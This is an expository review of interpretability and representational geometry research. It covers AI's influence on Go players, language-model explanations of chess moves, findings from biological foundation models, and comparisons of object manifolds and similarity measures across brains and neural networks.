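Professional Go players have been learning from AI for years without access to its representations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and others, which found that human players improved by breaking with traditional strategies after superhuman programs appeared.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured one way professional play changed between 1980 and 2026. They used the Go program KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend on each other. They put these dependencies into a matrix and took its largest eigenvalue, which they call strategic tension. When tension is high, a single move can affect many parts of the board.

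Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. It then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo, close to the level of a strong modern program. Because the rise began eight years before that match, AlphaGo can't be the only cause. Earlier, weaker programs may have contributed, since the rise coincided with their first major successes. Tension measures a style of play, so the increase does not by itself show that players became stronger.

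Go players can absorb an AI's style without being able to explain it. One leading professional told Michelle Kim, for *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing an intuition. Another person she interviewed said that top players had not yet worked out the general principles behind AI's moves. Access to a network's concepts could help most here, if researchers can find a way to communicate them.

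### Putting concepts into words

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid describing the concepts in words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) instead asked language models to explain in words why one chess move is better than another, using motifs written as short computer programs that return true or false for a position. The researchers did not look at a chess network's activations.

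A motif should be true of positions that follow the better move and false of those that follow the worse one. Press and Golubev added a stricter test, in which the motif should also be false of positions that begin along the good line but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of position. One motif from the language model Fable 5 checked only for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. It fitted the examples the model had seen, but it scored zero because it was true of every position in the stricter test.

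Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly for explanations. Press and Golubev then had the model build a collection of motifs that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and selected explanations from it, which raised the average to 29.6%. The same stricter test would be useful for concept vectors, which can also pick up an accidental difference between two lines.

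Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so the preference could be due to chance. The study did not test whether players played better after reading the explanations.

If a concept has no name, researchers can invent one. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a language model's vocabulary. For each word, they trained a single new vector on examples of a concept and left the rest of the model unchanged. They could then use the word in a prompt to control the concept, and ask the model what the word meant. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model's definition included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

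A definition like this may sound plausible and still be wrong, so Hewitt and colleagues tested it by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. Some definitions contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people would consider unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. A definition can therefore pass the test without helping a person understand the concept. The concepts named in the paper's summary, such as flattery and the length of a text, were also familiar to people already. To teach people something new, the method would have to start with a concept that only the model has.

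Interactive teaching might help with concepts that are hard to define. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model track what a person already understands and adapt its explanations. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero's, to find out why it rejected them.

The choice of examples matters too, especially when a lesson contains only four. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to choose pictures that would teach someone to recognise an invented creature. When participants could choose only one picture, they most often chose the creature in the middle of the range, but they spread their choices out when they could choose two or three. A rule that selects examples so that every creature is similar to at least one of them matched these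 choices better than a rule that selects the most typical ones. The same idea could help researchers choose puzzles for a chess concept, though Qiu and colleagues did not test whether anyone learned better from the chosen examples.

### Findings from biological models

In biology, researchers can compare what they find in a network with data from patients or laboratory experiments. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood, and found that the model's predictions relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments.

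To test this, Goodfire trained a much simpler classifier on fragment lengths alone, which achieved an AUROC of 0.78. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, the classifier also worked on an independent group of people. The signal is therefore less likely to have come from how one laboratory handled its samples.

This is a better test of whether people learned something than asking experts if an explanation sounds right, because the simple classifier works without the original model. The classifier does not show why fragment lengths differ in Alzheimer's disease, or whether they change early enough to be useful for diagnosis. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time and could help show when the lengths change. Goodfire, which again has a commercial interest, calls the result the first major finding in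 the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

Other biological models seem to contain less new knowledge than their activations suggest. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the directions found by sparse autoencoders matched entries in databases of known biology. The study also tested whether the models had learned which genes each transcription factor (a protein that turns genes on or off) controls. Even the more favourable of two tests found evidence of this for only 5 of 48 transcription factors.

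Kendiukhov also compared the models with experiments that use CRISPRi, a technique for reducing the activity of a chosen gene. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), the effects predicted from the models had the right direction only 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent which genes tend to be active together, not which genes affect which. Many of the directions found inside the models have sensible biological labels, but a biologist who treated them as causes would often choose the wrong gene to target.

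## Do brains and other networks arrive at the same structure?

Neuroscientists use many of the same methods as researchers who study artificial networks. They record the firing rates of many neurons at once, treat these rates as an activation, and train linear classifiers, which they call decoders, to read concepts from them. Some of the shapes they find resemble those in trained networks, which suggests that systems that learn similar tasks reach similar simple solutions. If so, a finding about one network should often hold for others, and perhaps for brains.

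### Untangling in the visual system

The eye sends images to the brain through about a million retinal ganglion cells. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension per cell. As a face turns, comes closer or catches different light, it produces different points, and all the points it can produce form a curved surface called the object manifold. DiCarlo and Cox argue that recognition is hard because the manifolds of different objects are tangled, like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The manifolds don't cross, so the retina's signals contain enough information to tell the objects apart, but no flat surface can separate them. Even when DiCarlo and Cox generated small images of two faces, with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting, the manifolds were badly tangled.

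DiCarlo and Cox propose that the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas running from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), untangles the manifolds step by step. By the end, a linear readout should be enough, and a single neuron could perform it. With collaborators, they had found that linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the firing rates of monkey IT neurons within 300 milliseconds of the picture appearing. Even the first IT spikes, at about 125 milliseconds, supported recognition. That leaves little time for signals to travel back down the chain and up again, so the first pass through the visual stream probably resembles the one-way flow through an image classifier.

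The trend extends beyond primates. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2017) tested rats with 23 views of each object. Objects were more linearly separable in a higher visual area than in V1, and decoders generalised better to new views.

### How many objects can a layer separate?

Separating two objects is easy for a layer with thousands of units. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) used a harder test in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. Suppose we show a layer of N units many views of each of P objects. We label each object "yes" or "no" at random and give all its views the same label. When N and P are large, a flat surface can almost always separate the "yes" views from the "no" views if P/N is below a threshold, called the manifold capacity α_c, and almost never can if P/N is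 above it.

If all views of an object produce the same activation, each manifold is a single point, and α_c is 2. This is the halfway point in Cover's theorem, P = 2N. At another extreme, each manifold fills an endless flat subspace with D dimensions. The separating surface must not cross any of these subspaces, so its weight vector has to be perpendicular to all of them, which uses up P·D of the N dimensions. That leaves P points to separate in N − PD dimensions, which is possible if P < 2(N − PD). Rearranging gives

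α_c = 1/(D + ½)

A layer with 1,000 units could separate about 2,000 objects if each were a point, but only about 95 if each filled ten dimensions. Real manifolds have a limited size, so capacity depends on their radius as well as their dimension. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes capacity as a measure of how tightly manifolds can be packed. If capacity is high, the manifolds stay separable even after projection into a space with few dimensions.

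Cohen and colleagues measured capacity in three image classifiers. In the raw pixels, photographs from one ImageNet class were no easier to separate than random groups of photographs. In the last layers, capacity was about ten times that of random groups. For sets of images made by shifting or distorting a single photograph by varying amounts, capacity rose by up to almost a hundredfold between the pixels and the last layer. Capacity improved very little in networks with random weights, so most of the improvement came from training.

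In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the effective dimension of the manifolds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20. Their radius, relative to the distance between their centres, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The fall in dimension mattered more than the fall in radius. When Cohen and colleagues recalculated capacity using each layer's measured dimension but kept the radius at its value in the pixels, they still got 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. No single operation explains the improvement. ReLU usually shrank the manifolds but increased their dimension, while pooling (keeping only the largest of several nearby values) reduced both radius and dimension but made the centres of different manifolds more alike.

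Because the labels are random, capacity is highest when every object is equally easy to group with any other. Cohen and colleagues note that clusters of similar objects lower capacity, even though they can help with particular tasks. An animal seldom needs to separate spiders, teapots and clouds from everything else. It does need to apply what it has learned about some objects to others, and capacity doesn't measure that.

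### Parallel directions in monkeys

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys on a task with a hidden rule. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four images at once, without any signal, so the monkeys got the first image after a switch wrong. But after seeing one or more images under the new rules, they did better than chance on those they had not yet seen, so they had apparently learned that the task had two sets of rules, or contexts.

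Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can form two groups of four in 35 ways. One of these groupings corresponds to context, one to reward and one to the correct action. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, and tested each grouping in two ways. In the ordinary test, they trained a linear decoder on some trials from every condition and tested it on other trials from the same conditions. In the stricter test, called cross-condition generalisation, they trained the decoder on some conditions and tested it on the rest. For example, a decoder could be trained to identify context from rewarded images only, then tested on unrewarded ones. This works well if the direction for context is the same in both cases, so they also calculated the cosine between the directions, which is the same quantity as the abstraction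 score.

Just before an image appeared, the ordinary decoder could read most of the 35 groupings from all three areas, but very few passed the stricter test. Context and reward passed it in all three areas. Action passed it in the prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, where the ordinary decoder could still read it.

If the directions for context, reward and action were exactly parallel across conditions, the eight conditions would form the corners of a box, and a flat surface could not separate groupings like exclusive-or. The recordings fit a distorted box better. Averaged over all 35 groupings, a decoder's accuracy was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image appeared and 0.88 to 0.89 afterwards, higher than in simulated boxes with the same cross-condition scores. The distortion lets a decoder separate many more groupings, while the directions stay parallel enough for it to generalise across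 conditions.

On trials where the monkeys made a mistake, cross-condition generalisation for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, which was not significant. This is only weak evidence that the monkeys' performance depends on geometry rather than on whether the information is present. Ordinary decoding fell nearly as much as generalisation did in the prefrontal areas, and its fall was not significant largely because the estimates were much more uncertain.

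Researchers have since recorded from patients having brain surgery. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) reports this kind of geometry in people. For *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), Chericoni, Diao and colleagues recorded hippocampal neurons while participants chased virtual prey with a joystick. Single neurons responded to mixtures of the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and to where the player was looking.

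### Geometry that changes with the task

In one of the prefrontal areas, a decoder could still identify the context with about 90% accuracy after the image appeared, but cross-condition generalisation had dropped to chance. Generalisation recovered before the next image, so the arrangement of the context information changed with the stage of the task even though the information stayed available throughout.

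Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used manifold capacity to find something similar in language models. They gave an eight-billion-parameter model 256 logical expressions, nested like "((True and False) or (True xor True))" but with 31 steps each. The model gave the right final answer 99.2% of the time when it could write out its reasoning and 59% of the time when it had to answer at once. For each step, the researchers grouped the activations by whether the correct result was true or false, then measured how few random dimensions were needed to separate the groups.

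The capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote that step's result, then fell. It rose again, by less, when the model needed the result for a later step. Linear probes did not reveal these changes, because their accuracy stayed high long after the step was over. Chun and colleagues saw the same pulses in a task about whether applicants met a list of criteria, and in two other models on the logic task. They suggest that the model makes only the concepts it currently needs highly separable, which keeps the number of dimensions in use low, at around ten by their estimates.

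The two studies measure different things, since manifold capacity doesn't require parallel directions. But both found that a concept can remain easy to decode while the geometry around it changes greatly. The result of comparing a brain with a network may therefore depend on when researchers measure them.

### Many tasks, one geometry

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. The eight digits can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways, and a decoder could read all 35 groupings from the last hidden layer. Only the two groupings that the network had learned to output passed the cross-condition test. A network trained by trial and error on a simulation of the monkeys' task developed a direction for context that passed the test in many, but not all, training runs.

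In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi studied how such geometry depends on the number of tasks. They started with five hidden variables, which could stand for properties such as a berry's colour and shape. One network scrambled these into a pattern that filled nearly 200 dimensions, with about 4% of its units active at a time. A second network received the scrambled pattern and learned several yes-or-no tasks, each dividing the space of the five variables with a random flat surface.

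With one task, the second network's activations collapsed onto a line and lost most other information. With eight tasks, a classifier trained on half of the space was over 90% accurate on the other half, even for a new task. With nine tasks, a linear regression trained on one half explained over 80% of the variance of a hidden variable in the other half. The network had recovered the variables' approximate values, although it was trained only on yes-or-no labels.

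This happens because the network's last step is linear, which makes training strengthen whatever part of the activations predicts all the answers linearly. If there are P tasks and D variables, the answers vary mainly within min(P, D) dimensions, because they all depend on the same few variables. With more tasks than variables, representing the variables once takes fewer dimensions than storing a separate answer for each task.

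The argument fails if the tasks have nothing in common. Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to one of two categories. Networks trained only on these random grid tasks did not recover the variables. But 15 tasks of the original kind were enough to produce a strongly abstract geometry, even when the networks were also trained on more than 45 random grid tasks. On this account, brains and networks should share parallel directions for variables that matter to many of their tasks, but there is no reason to expect such directions for other variables. This would be difficult to test in animals because hardly any experiments train an animal on more than a couple of tasks.

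Yang and colleagues tested a different prediction in macaques. In their theory, directions become more parallel with depth if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, so they should be more parallel in IT than in V4, which comes earlier. They used public recordings of responses to boats, tables, fruits and animals. Fruits and animals are natural, while tables and animals have limbs, which gives two concepts with two values each. They repeatedly drew 88 of the 168 recording sites in IT to match the 88 in V4.

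The abstraction score was higher in IT by 0.68 for both concepts. This supports the prediction, but the accuracy of decoders trained on one pair of categories and tested on the other is less impressive:

| Concept | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Has limbs | 37.1% | 59.9% |
| Natural | 38.9% | 65.5% |

The results for V4 are below the 50% that guessing would give, which means the directions there tended to point opposite ways, and the results for IT are only moderately above it. Most of the V4 sites came from one monkey and most of the IT sites from the other, but the difference was even larger when Yang and colleagues used only the first monkey. With four categories of eight objects each, the result could still depend on which objects the experimenters chose.

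### A running total in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have to carry information from one item of a sequence to the next. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied how the networks do this. They trained networks to read reviews word by word and judge at the end whether the review was positive.

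A recurrent network computes each new activation from the previous one and the current word:

h_(t+1) = F(h_t, x_t)

A fixed point is an activation h* that stays the same when no new information arrives, so that F(h*, 0) = h*. Researchers find fixed points by using gradient descent to minimise ‖F(h, 0) − h‖² from many starting activations. A small displacement δ from a fixed point becomes approximately Jδ one step later, where J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to h. Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ. Less than 1% of the displacement remains after seven words if λ is 0.5, but half remains after 69 words if λ is 0.99.

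In the trained networks, the fixed points (or points that moved only very slowly) lay approximately along a line, called a line attractor. Displacements along the line lasted a long time, while those in nearly all other directions soon died away. Positive words pushed the activation one way along the line and negative words the other, so the activation's position served as a running total that the final linear classifier could read. Line attractors appeared in simple recurrent networks and in two more elaborate designs with gates that control what to keep, and on more than one collection of reviews.

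That agreement is partly to be expected, because the task itself forces some of the structure, as it does with linear separability in the last layer of a classifier. A network that keeps a graded score in its activation needs a different stable state for each score, and these states naturally form a curve. Training also favours a fairly straight curve, because a linear classifier reads the result.

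In the same year, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared thousands of recurrent networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. The networks performed simple tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the last few signals. The overall shape of the activations differed greatly between network designs, but the arrangement of the fixed points and the way activations moved between them were often the same. Whether two networks have "the same structure" can therefore depend on what we compare.

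### Comparing whole representations

Two systems rarely have units that correspond one to one, and a brain scan and a network don't even have the same kind of units. Researchers therefore usually compare how each system relates the inputs to each other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how much each system's responses differ for every pair of inputs, then correlates these differences between the two systems.

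Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is closely related. We subtract the average activation in each system and then calculate the dot product for every pair of inputs i and j, which gives a table K for one system and L for the other. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The CKA score is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating all the activations doesn't change it, but stretching them along one axis can. Suppose two networks answer the same two unrelated yes-or-no questions. In one network, the first answer moves the activation to 3 or −3 along one axis, and the second moves it to 1 or −1 along another. In the other network, the sizes are reversed. Multiplying one axis by three and dividing the other by three turns either set of activations into the other. But if all four combinations of answers are equally common, the CKA score is only 0.22. A third common method, which uses linear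 regression to predict one system's activations from the other's, would give a perfect score.

### Do large models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the boldest claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as models become larger and better, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the world, whatever kind of data they learned from. They measured agreement between two models as the share of an input's nearest neighbours that are the same in both. On pictures and their captions, better language models tended to agree more with vision models. The researchers suggest three causes: a model that must do many tasks has fewer possible solutions, a larger model is more likely to find a good one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. But the highest agreement between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 on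 a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open how to interpret that score.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Jha, Zhang and colleagues, gives evidence of shared structure in how different models represent text. It presents a method that learns to translate the vectors one model gives to texts into those of another, without any examples of the same text encoded by both. For some pairs of models, the cosine between the translation and the true vector reached 0.92. This would be impossible unless the two sets of points had very similar shapes.

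*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. The paper corrected for this by comparing each score with those for shuffled inputs. Most of the convergence then disappeared from measures of overall shape, such as CKA, but networks still matched in which inputs were near neighbours. This supports a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are similar but not on the large-scale arrangement.

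Similarity scores can also be too low. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that represent exactly the same n concepts with m units each, where m is smaller than n. Each network stores the concepts as y = Az, where z lists their values and the columns of A are their directions. If the concepts are uncorrelated and equally variable, the RSA and CKA scores depend only on the two networks' matrices A. If each network's directions are random, the expected score is approximately

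m / (m + n)

Two networks that each store the same 10,000 concepts in 1,000 units would score only about 0.09. A pair that shares only some of its concepts can score higher if its networks have more units.

If only a few concepts are active at a time, they can be recovered from the activations. Liu and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders in simulations, and similarity between networks with the same concepts returned to nearly 1 when there were enough units. Similarity also rose after this step in real vision and language models. This is consistent with superposition but less conclusive than the simulations, because nobody knows the true concepts in those models. The calculation also assumes that networks add up concept directions, and it describes the worst case, where the two sets of directions are unrelated.

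Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite error, in which two systems look alike because they share simple concepts. This may be one reason networks with very different designs match brain recordings about equally well. It also affects the upper limit researchers often set for a model's match, which is how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. People may compute the same difficult thing in incompatible ways. A model could then reach the limit by matching what people share, and still lack something they all compute.

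Networks can produce almost identical outputs and still have different internal structures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture by computing a colour for every position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and the outputs were almost identical. In the bred network for a skull, for example, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. The researchers call the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled.

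These networks only had to reproduce one picture, so the task didn't reward a separate control for the mouth. In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, by contrast, the network had to learn many related tasks, which pushed it to find the underlying variables. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but an experiment on networks this small can't establish whether they do. It does show that two systems can produce the same output with different internal structures, and that how a network learns can affect which structure it develops.

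### Which training makes a network resemble a brain?

Getting better at a task does not always make a system more like others that do it. For years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted brain responses better. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that this relationship had reversed. As accuracy on ImageNet continued to rise, newer networks became worse at predicting activity in monkey IT, and they relied on different parts of the images. The match improved when additional training encouraged networks to use the parts people consider important.

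One possible explanation is that telling a thousand classes apart is the wrong task. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch on the same photographs but with 2 to 64 broad classes. To create the classes, they found the directions along which an existing network's activations varied most and split the photographs at the median of each. Three splits give eight classes, so each label carries at most 3 bits, compared with about 10 for a thousand classes.

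Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the thousand-class network in their similarity to human brain scans and to recordings from macaque IT. They also better matched the similarity judgements of about 12,000 people, who had chosen the odd one out of three pictures in 4.7 million trials. Networks trained on coarse classes matched these judgements better than every other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which had learned from far more data. But networks trained on classes based on raw pixels resembled the higher visual areas less than an untrained network did.

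The labels came from networks that had already learned a great deal, but Mehta and Bonner found similar trends with broad categories they defined by hand. The use of RSA to compute these scores is a more serious concern. If broad distinctions, such as animal or object, account for most of the variance in the brain, then training a network on broad distinctions could raise its score without making it more human-like in other ways. But networks trained on coarse labels still did as well as those trained on a thousand classes when the researchers used linear regression, which can adjust the weight of each distinction. The match is therefore not just a product of RSA, although RSA might explain part of the advantage over other models.

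*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that human vision has its structure because people must constantly learn new distinctions from a few examples. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to define thousands of tasks, such as recognising small animals or things made of fabric. A model then received a sequence of pictures and had to work out the current task from feedback on earlier pictures. Its inputs came from one of four existing vision models with fixed weights.

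For all four, the resulting representation predicted people's odd-one-out choices and activity in the higher visual areas better than the original did. In an experiment where people learned which objects earned rewards, it was an improvement for only two of the four. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it did not need to infer which task it was doing. This model usually resembled people less. Training on many tasks was enough to produce parallel directions in Johnston and Fusi's networks, but these results suggest that it is not enough to match human judgements.

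Demircan and colleagues applied only a linear transformation to the original representation of each picture, so any concept that a linear probe can read from the new activations was already linearly readable from the old ones. The training could only change how much each distinction counts. That is enough to change which two of three pictures are closest together, and it can also help a regression that penalises large weights to predict brain activity. At least in this case, the original vision models already had the distinctions that people use, but did not weight them as people do.
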